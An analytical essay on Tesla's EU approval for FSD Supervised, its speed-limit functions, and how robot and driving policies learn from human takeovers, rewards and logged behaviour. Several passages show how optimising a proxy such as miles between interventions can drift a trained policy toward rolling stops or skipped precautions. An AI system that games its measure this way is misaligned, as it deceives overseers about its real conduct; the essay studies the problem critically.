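EU rules let a national authority approve a technology that conflicts with existing standards if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe. The approval at first applies only in that country. Other member states can recognise it early, and the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, which represents all the member states, votes on whether to extend it across the EU. Tesla applied through the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, and asked for five exemptions, the fifth of which is for contextual speed.

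The RDW approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of the RDW's own testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. The RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In the first months after approval, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres, roughly 600 per car, "without any relevant incidents". This is reassuring about crashes, but speeding on a quiet street usually causes no incident to report.

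By mid-June, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had also allowed the system. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern, but that Estonia had approved it because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility (Claims Journal, 2026). Sweden's Transport Administration, however, recommended voting against the system unless its concerns were met, according to Just Auto, and Finland and Norway also raised concerns. Greece's transport ministry objected to Tesla's use of "data from the other side of the Atlantic", InsideEVs reports, although it accepted that the system should greatly reduce accidents. The RDW itself says that the American and European versions are not comparable.

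In late September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit, called on member states to reject both speed functions. By then France and Czechia had also expressed concern about speeding, according to Týden.cz's *Spor o Tesla FSD v Evropě sílí* (2026). Elon Musk responded that the delays would lead to deaths.

Germany's transport ministry said that Tesla had agreed in September to a maximum of 10 per cent over the limit and to a new name, though *Tesla-FSD* (Schock, 2026) found no confirmation from Tesla. On 3 November, the RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin from 50 to 10 per cent, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Afonso describes a cap on how far the software can exceed speed limits. Read literally, that covers contextual speed as well as the offset.

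The committee had discussed Tesla's assisted-driving system at two meetings without voting. Its next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had approved the system themselves, but the European Commission still wanted further safety changes before any EU-wide approval (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

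### What Tesla's speed study measured

Tesla's main evidence for contextual speed is the eighth study in its dossier for regulators. The company randomly selected 708 moments from driving by its European engineering fleet, whose drivers are trained staff. Each moment had to meet these conditions:

- At least one other vehicle was ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction.
- The contextual function had raised the car's maximum speed above the limit the system had determined.
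- The car was driving faster than that limit.
- The car was on a city street or a road with controlled access, such as a motorway.

Tesla removed 28 samples in which the car or the typical nearby vehicle was going slower than 25 km/h. In 668 of the remaining 680, or 98 per cent, the car drove at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic. In the other 12 it drove slightly above the median, but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

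These figures don't measure how often the car speeds, because Tesla included only moments when the car was already above the limit it had determined. Suppose one car exceeds that limit in 10 of every 1,000 moments and another in 500. If both stay behind the traffic in 98 per cent of those moments, they get the same result. To measure how often the car speeds, Tesla would have to sample all driving and calculate the share spent above the limit.

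The study also doesn't check the system's limit against the real one. If the system had set a limit of 50 km/h on a road where 80 was legal, a car doing 70 would count as speeding although it was driving lawfully. Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly determined limits without causing excessive speeding, but the published result doesn't show how many of the 680 limits were wrong or how far above them the car was travelling.

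Even the comparison with traffic is easier to pass than it looks, because a sample needs only one other vehicle, whose speed is then both the median and the fastest. If that vehicle is directly ahead on a single-lane street, the Tesla can't drive faster for long without hitting it. If it is behind, its driver may be matching the Tesla's speed. The result does make it unlikely that the Tesla races past everyone else whenever the contextual function raises its maximum speed, but regulators were worried about more than that.

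### Thirty-kilometre zones around Brussels

In July 2026, the Belgian non-profit johanna.be drove one Model 3 for three days and about 400 kilometres to test how the system behaves on streets where people walk and cycle. It published its report in September. The speed limit is 30 km/h on most Brussels roads and 20 km/h in residential zones known as *woonerven* (Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*).

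johanna.be's summary of the study, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), reports that the car broke the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h segments tested in the Brussels region, and that its speed averaged 44 km/h where it sped. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the car sped in 16 of 29 segments, and that 44 km/h is the average of its highest speed in each of the 16. The car therefore usually drove more slowly than that in those segments. It also exceeded 20 km/h in 5 of 12 residential zones.

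Even if the 29 segments had been a random sample of Brussels streets, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 38 and 72 per cent, and the group didn't choose them at random. One car with one software version also can't represent the whole fleet. But the test answers a question that Tesla's speed study leaves open, because the group counted the segments where the car kept to the limit as well as those where it didn't.

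The testers had set the offset to zero and switched contextual speed off, so neither of the disputed functions caused the speeding. The car displayed too high a limit in roughly 90 per cent of the segments. In some cases the screen briefly showed that the cameras had detected the 30 km/h sign, then went back to showing 50. The error in those cases came after detection, perhaps from an outdated map or a wrong assumption about how far the zone extended.

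An error about the limit is therefore the most likely main cause, but it doesn't explain everything. Ninety per cent of 29 is about 26 segments, and the car sped in only 16, so it must have kept to 30 in around ten segments while displaying a higher limit. Something else also affected its speed, perhaps slower traffic, the width of the street or driving learned from people. Reported speeds were higher when traffic was flowing freely, which suggests that other cars slowed the Tesla down more often than they led it to speed up. Measuring how fast people drive on the same 29 segments would help to show whether the policy had also learned to speed from human drivers.

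The car was otherwise courteous, generally giving way to pedestrians and cyclists and behaving cautiously around them. But on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake, and the supervising driver stopped several attempts. It seems to have learned universal courtesies better than this local rule.

Tesla's own European tests include similar places, and the results look much better. On fixed routes in six other cities, the system passed 196 of 199 tests in "living streets", where pedestrians have priority, and 649 of 652 in school zones. But as with the stop signs on those routes, a pass meant in practice that the safety driver had not intervened. A driver who sees 50 on the screen may not object to the car going 40.

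### What a 10 per cent cap changes

The old margin was a percentage of the detected limit. If the new cap works the same way, its effect depends on whether the car has detected the limit correctly.

| Real limit | Limit the car detects | Maximum with a 50% margin | Maximum with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
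| 50 km/h | 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |

In the second row, which matches the Brussels error, the capped car could still travel 83 per cent above the real limit. The cap is effective against deliberate speeding when the car has the right limit, but it does little when the car mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone.

The last row shows that a Tesla can no longer get close to 50 without the driver's help if it wrongly registers the limit as 30. With a margin of 50 per cent, it could at least reach 45.

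### The arguments over the margin

The best reason for allowing a speed offset is that the system can misread the limit. Traficom reports the argument that drivers need some flexibility when the system has the wrong limit and the car would otherwise go too slowly. In Tesla's fixed-route tests, safety drivers took over in 68 of 3,539 encounters with digital speed signs. In one set of daytime results, they took over in 33 of 248, or 13 per cent. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026), who tried the system in Australia for 100 days, found that it also had trouble with limits that apply only at certain times, such as those outside schools.

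But the offset is a clumsy remedy, because the driver sets it in advance and it applies even to limits the car has read correctly. A driver who notices that the car is going too slowly can press the accelerator. Contextual speed suits the problem better, because other traffic is evidence about the limit. If the system has the limit as 30 and every car on a wide road is doing 80, the system is probably wrong, whereas cars doing 38 are probably speeding.

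The RDW relies on supervision. It holds that the driver stays responsible, that the car monitors the driver's attention closely, and that the whole system is at least as safe as other driver assistance. Tesla also defends the offset by saying that a person is ultimately in control. Supervision works for mistakes the driver can see, like drifting towards a kerb. It works less well for speed in Brussels, because the car gave the driver the same wrong limit it was using.

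ETSC's argument is mainly legal. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) objects to both functions, but its complaint about the offset is more awkward for Tesla. Tesla's fifth exemption request concerns speed that the system adjusts to traffic. According to ETSC, Tesla never asked for an exemption that would let drivers use the offset to exceed the limit. If so, the Dutch approval allowed something outside the exemptions that Tesla had to justify with evidence, and reducing the margin would not fix the problem.

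The vote will also affect other manufacturers. If the member states authorise the system, the Commission must propose changes to UN Regulation 171, which governs this kind of driver assistance (ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*). Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same exemptions. About 6,500 cars in Finland can run Tesla's system, or 0.24 per cent of the country's passenger cars, so the decision would have little effect there at first but could have a large one once other manufacturers use the exemptions.

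Tesla argues that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers don't. Traficom's Jukka Juhola agrees that "speeding is very common in Finland," but infers that it may become just as common among people using the system, so the assessment has to cover what happens then. Traficom was also concerned that a system based on deep learning may cope badly with situations missing from its training. Driving unusually fast for the surroundings, because the driver chose a high offset, could be one such situation.

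Traficom did not dispute the system's safety benefits, and its overall view was positive. It also had doubts about more than speeding, such as whether drivers could take back the steering quickly enough after a sudden mistake, and how the system would overtake on winding two-way roads. Even if Tesla is right that the system prevents crashes, that would not by itself justify the offset, since the system could have the same benefits without it.

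### Speed, speed differences and crashes

One argument for matching the speed of traffic is that it reduces overtaking. Suppose the traffic in one lane moves at 60 km/h, with ten cars in every kilometre. A car doing 50 km/h in the next lane is overtaken by 100 of them an hour, because the traffic gains 10 kilometres on it in that time. At 55 km/h, 50 cars overtake it, and at 60 none do. Each overtaking is a chance for someone to misjudge a gap, and on a two-way road it can put a driver in front of oncoming traffic.

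*Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (Solomon, 1964), an American study, found that crash rates were lowest for cars travelling near the average speed of traffic and much higher for the slowest and fastest cars. But many slow cars in such data are slowing down to turn, and turning is dangerous in itself. When *Accidents, Speed Deviation and Speed Limits* (West and Dunn, 1971) left out turning vehicles, much of the extra risk for slow cars disappeared.

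Later work in cities found the danger mostly among faster cars. *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (Kloeden, McLean and colleagues, 1997) studied Adelaide roads with a 60 km/h limit. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with every 5 km/h above 60, with no significant increase for cars travelling below 60. *Driving speed and the risk of road crashes* (Aarts and van Schagen, 2006), a review of the field, concluded that cars moving much faster than surrounding traffic crash more often, and that the evidence on much slower cars was inconclusive.

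This only weakly supports matching traffic that is speeding. It does support Tesla's claim that the car should not outrun the traffic, and the speed study suggests that the car rarely does. But the risk also depends on how fast the traffic itself is moving. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model to Describe the Effect of Speed on Safety*, estimated that fatal crashes rise with roughly the fourth power of the average speed on a road. By that estimate, fatal crashes would rise by about 22 per cent if everyone drove 5 per cent faster, and by 46 per cent if everyone drove 10 per cent faster. Later estimates for urban roads are lower, but they also show fatal crashes rising with speed.

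A car that keeps to the speed limit when others are speeding slightly lowers the average speed of traffic, and on a street with one lane each way it also holds back everyone behind it. A large fleet of such cars could slow traffic across a whole city, which would annoy many drivers and probably save lives. But some of those drivers would overtake dangerously or follow too closely, and nobody has yet measured the net effect with thousands of automated cars on the road.

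For pedestrians, the car's own speed matters far more than its difference from other cars' speeds. Suppose a child steps out, and a driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. A car doing 30 km/h stops in 13.3 metres. A car doing 44 km/h travels 12.2 metres before braking begins, so it is still moving at about 42 km/h where the slower car would have stopped. Faster reactions only partly offset the higher speed. If software reacts in half a second, the car doing 30 km/h stops in 9.1 metres, and the one doing 44 km/h is still moving at 37 km/h at that point. According to a World Health Organization comparison that johanna.be cites, a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

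The argument for matching traffic is therefore strongest on motorways, where nobody is walking and most conflicts are between cars, and weakest in 30 km/h zones. Tesla's speed study combines motorways and city streets in one figure, so readers can't see how the two differ, which is the most important comparison.

### When an automated car may break a rule

Before Tesla's European application, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked in their consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2018) whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, edge through a group of pedestrians or exceed the speed limit. On speed, they asked only about the tolerances that the authorities already accept in practice. British police guidance suggests taking action against drivers who exceed the limit by at least 10 per cent plus 2 mph, which means from 35 mph in a 30 mph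 zone.

A tolerance like this exists partly because speedometers are imprecise and people's attention wanders. Software that measures its speed accurately needs it less. If a company programs its cars to use the whole tolerance, an allowance for human error becomes a higher speed limit. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also allows some room for error, treating a vehicle as driving itself legally if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A car designed to speed whenever its neighbours do would have trouble meeting that test on a road where most people speed. The test doesn't apply to Tesla's system, because a driver supervises it.

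Gerdes and Thornton (2015), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the engineering choice behind such rules. Software that plans a car's path can treat a law as a constraint, which it may never break, or as a cost, which it weighs against other aims. Their example is a car whose lane is blocked on a road with a double yellow line. The car waits behind the obstacle indefinitely if the line is a constraint, but if the line is a cost, it can cross when the way is clear, as most people would.

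A simple formula shows what happens when speed is a cost. Let *L* be the limit and *T* the speed of the traffic, with *T* higher than *L*. Suppose the car picks the speed *v* that minimises

*a*(*T* − *v*)² + *b*(*v* − *L*)²

where *a* is the weight on keeping up and *b* the weight on obeying the limit. The best speed is then (*aT* + *bL*)/(*a* + *b*). With a limit of 50 and traffic at 60, equal weights give 55 km/h. If the law counts nine times as much as keeping up, the car drives at 51. It reaches exactly 50 only if the weight on keeping up is zero or the limit becomes a constraint.

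In hand-written software, an engineer has to choose *a* and *b*, and a regulator can ask to see them. A policy trained on human driving contains no such numbers, but it can behave as though it had taken them from the drivers it copied. Former Tesla labellers reported frequent speeding in American clips, which would fit a policy with a low *b* but doesn't show where that low value came from. The 10 per cent cap then limits the resulting speed without revealing the underlying trade-off.

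The blocked lane also differs from speeding traffic because the obstacle gives the car a reason to cross that anyone can check on the video, and the exception ends once the car has passed it. Traffic that speeds every day creates a permanent exception, justified only by other people breaking the rule. A misread speed limit is more like the blocked lane, because the surrounding traffic is evidence that the car has made a mistake.

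That points to a narrower permission than Tesla requested. The car could exceed its detected limit only when it had good evidence that the limit was wrong, and never in a zone whose sign it had just read. It would log each occasion, and comparing the log with the real limits would show regulators how often the car had corrected an error and how often it had only matched speeding traffic.

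## What do human takeovers teach a deployed robot?

Takeovers teach a robot what its supervisors won't tolerate. This includes most dangerous behaviour, but it can also include lawful driving that feels slow, and it excludes rule-breaking that people don't mind. A developer who judges a policy only by how rarely people take over can therefore train it to break more rules.

Learning from takeovers is a loop in which the policy acts, a person steps in when something seems wrong, the developer stores the correction, and the next version trains on it. The corrections supply the recovery examples that careful demonstrations lack.

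### From one driver to a fleet

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, adapted DAgger, the method in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the policy has reached. In some versions of DAgger, control passes at random between the expert and the policy from one moment to the next. Kelly and colleagues argue that a human driver then feels a lag in the controls and starts to drive differently, which spoils the data. HG-DAgger leaves the driver in full control for as long as a correction lasts:

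1. The policy drives until the driver judges that the car is in an unsafe situation.
2. The driver takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy.
3. The software adds the driver's actions during the takeover, and nothing else from the drive, to the training data.
4. After several drives, the developer retrains the policy on all the data collected so far.

The researchers' test car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, policies trained with HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger or behaviour cloning, judged by how often they collided or left the road. In the last round the driver supplied fewer corrections because the policy seldom got into unsafe situations.

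HG-DAgger defines safety only by the driver's judgement. If the driver is comfortable at 10 mph over the limit, the data will contain no corrections for driving at that speed. The method also trains several networks, uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, and sets a safety threshold from the level of uncertainty at which the driver took over. A nervous driver who intervenes early would probably produce a stricter threshold than a relaxed one.

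One person can't watch many robots at once, so *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses software to decide which robots get human help. The software scores every robot and sends each available supervisor to the one with the highest score. The paper's proposed version gives priority to robots that have failed and can't continue, then to robots whose networks predict different actions, then to robots likely to fail soon. Early in training, it leaves failed robots idle so that supervisors can focus on corrections that improve the policy.

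Hoque and colleagues measured the return on human effort, which is the fleet's total reward divided by the time people spend helping, adjusted for the numbers of people and robots. In a test with 100 simulated robots and 10 programs acting as supervisors, their method scored up to 8.8 times higher than the alternatives. With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small, partly because the people chose arbitrarily between equally good ways to push a block, which made the policy look uncertain when it didn't need help.

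This way of allocating supervisors' attention could easily miss a learned bad habit. If every driver in the data rolled through stop signs, the networks would all predict the same rolling stop and the car would be in no danger of getting stuck, so nothing would trigger a call to a supervisor. Fleet-DAgger also assumes all supervisors would act alike. If a cautious supervisor and a hurried one handle the same situation differently, the policy learns a blend, as it does from drivers in two cities with different rules.

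### Learning from corrections and results

Newer systems also learn from what robots do without help. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso with a method called RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe. One round works like this:

1. Robots attempt the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert teleoperator corrects some attempts while they are under way.
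2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and it treats failure as a very long delay.
3. The software uses these predictions to estimate how much each action improved the outcome. It marks the action "positive" if the improvement exceeds a threshold and "negative" if it doesn't. It marks every human correction "positive".
4. The policy trains on all the actions together with their marks. In use, the robot runs with the mark set to "positive".

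Learning from the robots' attempts more than doubled the number of successful espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. For box assembly, each round used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. The rate of finished boxes fell after the first round and doubled after the second.

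Amin and colleagues write that marking all corrections "positive" makes sense if "human experts always provide good corrective actions". They acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that taking over disrupts the task. If a teleoperator forces a stuck lid during a correction, the policy learns that forcing the lid was good, even though the same movement could have been marked "negative" if the robot had made it on its own.

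The reward also trades off time against care, because each step subtracts one point and a failure subtracts a large fixed number. Suppose a failure subtracts 10,000 points and the robot can save 100 steps by skipping a check. Skipping it raises the average reward as long as it causes less than about one extra failure per 100 attempts. The robot loses no points for damage that the labeller doesn't notice.

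But the success label can also remove a habit. In one experiment, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The team counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts without any human corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Labelling a shortcut as a failure might work equally well, provided the labeller can see the shortcut.

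Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trust corrections less in *Learning while Deploying*. Their system stores a correction like any other action and rewards it only if the attempt succeeds. Sixteen two-armed AgiBot robots practised eight tasks for four hours, sending their data to train one shared policy and receiving updates as they worked. The policy scored 0.95 on average and 0.91 on the four longest tasks, such as brewing tea. On those four, the team's own version of RECAP scored 0.77, a version of HG-DAgger 0.73, and training on demonstrations alone 0.68. Evaluators scored whether the robot completed each step, so a robot could get full marks after skipping a precaution.

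Human corrections may become less important as fleets grow. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes shared training on up to 96 robots with no additional expert actions. In such a system, the policy would learn people's standards mainly from the original demonstrations and the definition of success.

### Why did the driver take over?

In a car, the person who takes over is often a customer with a journey to finish. Suppose a driver presses the accelerator while the car is waiting to turn left or has stopped at a sign. The log shows much the same pedal movement in each of these cases:

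| Reason | What happened | What the policy should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The car stopped halfway across the junction with traffic approaching | Clear the junction |
| Impatience | The car let a gap pass that the driver would have taken | Possibly nothing |
| Embarrassment | The driver behind honked | Possibly nothing |
| Dislike of a lawful manoeuvre | The car made a full stop at an empty junction | Nothing, if the company wants full stops |

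Tesla's engineers noticed that drivers in San Francisco's Sunset District often took control from FSD, according to a former employee quoted in The Information's *How Tesla Used a San Francisco Neighborhood to Improve Its Driverless Technology*. The cars were hesitating at left turns on two-way streets, some of them divided by public transport lanes. Tesla sent dozens of test drivers to the area and quickly updated the software in their cars.

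Tesla could see from the takeovers where its cars had a problem, but the drivers could have had several motives. Some may have taken over because hesitating in front of oncoming traffic can be dangerous. Others may have lost patience, with a queue behind them, while the car sensibly waited for a large gap beside a transport lane. If Tesla had trained its cars to copy all these takeovers, the cars might have learned to accept smaller gaps as well as to hesitate less.

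Logs can narrow down why a driver took over. A driver who brakes hard as another car approaches was probably worried about a crash, whereas one who accelerates away from a stop sign at an empty junction was probably impatient. The most direct method is to ask the driver soon afterwards. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents software that records why a team admitted each robot run to its training data, along with the evidence and any later change to that decision. A car company could store the driver's stated reason in the same way.

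The absence of a takeover is just as ambiguous. On Tesla's European test routes, for example, a driver who didn't take over may have approved of what the car did, tolerated it or failed to notice it.

### Miles without intervention as a target

Musk made the distance between takeovers Tesla's main measure of progress. In *Cars that learn from humans*, a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography, he tells the FSD team to start every meeting with the latest miles per intervention and to check the score daily, as in a video game. When asked what the training should optimise, he answered "higher miles between interventions".

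The measure is simple, and it is relevant because a car with nobody in the driver's seat has to drive without takeovers. Early in development, when many takeovers prevent crashes, a rising score probably means safer driving.

But the score also depends on where people drive. Suppose drivers take over once every 700 miles on highways and once every 100 miles in cities. If half the miles are on highways, the overall figure is 175 miles per takeover. If the highway share rises to 80 per cent, the figure becomes 318, although the car drives no better. Published comparisons can mix road types. Fortune (2025) compared Tesla's 724 highway miles per intervention with Waymo's 2023 figure of 17,311 miles, which was not limited to highways.

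The definition of an intervention matters too. In October 2024, Musk predicted that FSD would soon exceed 10,000 miles between "critical interventions" (Fortune, 2024). Counting only critical takeovers would improve the measure by leaving out most takeovers caused by impatience. But it could also leave out takeovers by drivers who slowed a speeding car, if the company didn't consider those critical.

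An invented example shows what happens when a company trains on this measure. A policy makes full stops at half of all stop signs and rolls through the other half. Drivers override 10 per cent of the full stops, because they are in a hurry, and 2 per cent of the rolling stops. The company keeps only trips without takeovers and trains the next version to copy them. If *p* is the share of full stops, the share in the next version is

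0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.98(1 − *p*))

| Rounds of retraining | Full stops | Stop signs per takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.7 |
| 1 | 48% | 17.2 |
| 5 | 40% | 19.4 |
| 10 | 30% | 22.8 |
| 20 | 15% | 30.9 |

After ten rounds, the car goes 37 per cent farther between takeovers at stop signs, and it makes full stops much less often. Nobody at the company has decided to allow rolling stops. Each round looks like a small improvement, and a drop of two percentage points in the rate of full stops would be easy to miss.

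The drift can be faster if the car drives each trip in one style, rather than behaving independently at each sign as in the table. If each trip has ten signs, a trip of full stops survives with probability 0.9¹⁰ and a trip of rolling stops with probability 0.98¹⁰. Full stops then fall to 30 per cent after one round.

Keeping the interrupted trips doesn't solve the problem if the company trains on the drivers' corrections. Suppose each overridden full stop becomes an example of rolling through, and each overridden rolling stop becomes an example of stopping. The share of full stops falls to 46 per cent after one round and 26 per cent after ten, then settles at 17 per cent, where the two kinds of override balance. RECAP's reward would also favour rolling stops, since they take fewer steps and a labeller might call both kinds of trip a success.

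The drift is slow when the policy starts with few rolling stops, and it reverses when supervisors override them more often than full stops. A policy that starts with 99 per cent full stops still makes full stops 98 per cent of the time after ten rounds, because the data contains few rolling stops to favour. If trained safety drivers overrode 10 per cent of rolling stops and 2 per cent of full stops, the same procedure would raise full stops from 50 to 70 per cent in ten rounds. The procedure amplifies whatever the supervisors tolerate, so a company that wants lawful driving needs supervisors who insist on it, or a separate count of violations.

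*Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, recommends reporting the human intervention rate alongside success, completion time, precision, recovery from failures and safety incidents. Reporting all of these is much better than reporting a single score. But a rolling stop at an empty junction would improve a car's completion time and might not affect the other measures, so cars also need a measure of how well they follow traffic rules.

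### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so the company's staff help remotely. At Waymo, the car usually starts the exchange by sending a question, and an agent replies with advice that the software can use or reject, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. The cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. Agents spend some of that time waiting, so the figure doesn't show how often cars request help.

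What staff can do varies between companies:

- Waymo's agents answer questions about the scene. Only its Event Response Team, based in the United States, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).
- Aurora's specialists advise driverless trucks on situations such as an unusual road closure. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that the truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.
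- May Mobility's agents can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.
- Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

May Mobility's arrangement reveals the most about norms. The vehicle proposes an exception to its usual behaviour and a person decides whether to allow it, so a log of the approvals would show which exceptions the company accepts in practice.

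The public can't see such logs. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles. May Mobility replied that companies don't measure this in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. That is a fair objection to using the numbers to rank companies, but a standard definition would resolve it.

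Remote advice has led a car to break the law at least once. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

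The car had behaved correctly until it received the answer. Waymo's school-bus recall the month before may not prevent such cases, because a person can overrule even a better bus detector. Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame, but licensing and delay are both unlikely explanations. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. The car was also stopped, so a delay of a fraction of a second should have made little difference.

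The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the agent may have misread the video or answered too quickly. Aurora tracks the efficiency of its remote specialists, and if other companies do the same, their agents could feel some of the pressure that quotas put on teleoperators.

Mistakes like this can also enter training data. Aurora records its assistance sessions and reviews them to improve its product. If a company used its agents' answers as labels without checking them, the Austin exchange would become a training example in which a school bus with flashing lights is labeled "no active signals". Data from the surrounding traffic would reinforce the error, because five human drivers passed the same bus while it was stopped.

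## Can values be inferred from logged behaviour?

Researchers can infer from a log of people's driving how they trade time against risk, but only by assuming how people turn preferences into choices. Different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about preferences from the same log. Even a correct account of what drivers want wouldn't be enough to predict what a policy trained on their driving will do in a new place.

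### Rewards from odds

Behaviour cloning copies what people did, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, a numerical score for each action or outcome, that would explain why they did it. People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually assume that they are more likely, but not certain, to choose higher-scoring actions. In the most common model, a person chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(β*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the person almost never picks the worse option. The researcher searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely.

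The invented stop-sign log has 995 rolling stops and 5 full stops, or odds of 199 to 1. Under the model, those odds equal exp(β[*R*(roll) − *R*(stop)]). Taking logarithms gives

β[*R*(roll) − *R*(stop)] = ln 199 ≈ 5.3

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that matters to them. On that reading, the five full stops were not lapses. The drivers may have seen a police car that the cameras missed.

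### Strong preferences and consistent choices

Logged choices determine only the product of β, which measures how consistently a driver chooses the higher-reward option, and the difference in reward between the options. A driver with a strong preference who chooses erratically can therefore leave the same record as one with a weak preference who chooses consistently. The two would react very differently if rolling through a stop sign began to cost $2.

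| | Strong preference, erratic choice | Weak preference, consistent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of rolling over stopping | $5.30 | $1.00 |
| β, per dollar | 1 | 5.3 |
| Rolls before the charge | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Rolls after the charge | 96% | 0.5% |

Nobody could predict the effect of the charge from the original log. But the researcher could distinguish the two drivers using a log recorded after the charge, because the dollar amount of the charge is known.

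Ratios are easier to recover, because β cancels out. In the earlier example, nine in ten drivers roll through an open junction, but only two in ten do so where a hedge hides the side road. Rolling saves two seconds in both places. If saving time is the only thing that matters at the open junctions, two seconds are worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, which is 1.1 units per second. At the hedge, the log odds fall from 2.2 to −1.4, a drop of 3.6 units. Drivers therefore weigh the hidden view as heavily as about 3.3 seconds of waiting.

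That figure comes close to measuring a value, but it combines how likely drivers think a crash is with how much they would mind one. A driver who cares about cyclists but thinks they are rare could produce the same figure as one who cares less but expects to meet them more often.

### Many rewards for the same driving

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good. The exponential model rules out this reward, because under it the model would predict as many full stops as rolling ones, but many others remain.

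They remain because driving is a sequence of choices, and a reward can arrive now or later. Suppose a researcher gives every situation *s* an arbitrary number *h*(*s*) and changes the reward to

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γE[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

where *s*′ is the next situation, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is the weight a person gives to the next step compared with this one. Over a whole trip, the added numbers cancel except for the one at the start, which the driver can't change. The best choices therefore stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats this as a fact about the model, which no better method of estimation can remove.

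Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often people take it. This reward fits the logged behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why people act that way. Suppose drivers start braking 40 metres before a stop line because their cars need that distance. A reward for braking at 40 metres fits their behaviour as well as a penalty for overshooting the line. In a van with weaker brakes, a driver guided by the penalty would brake earlier, but a driver guided by the reward would still brake at 40 metres and overshoot the line.

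Some newer methods try to separate what people want from the effects of the vehicle and the road. In a test described by Rawat and Rust, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by imitation failed completely, but a reward learned by one of these methods let the robot find a way to crawl. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if actions have fully predictable effects, which they don't in traffic, and if the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action.

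### Preferences and irrationality

People also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The same rolling stops then have at least three explanations:

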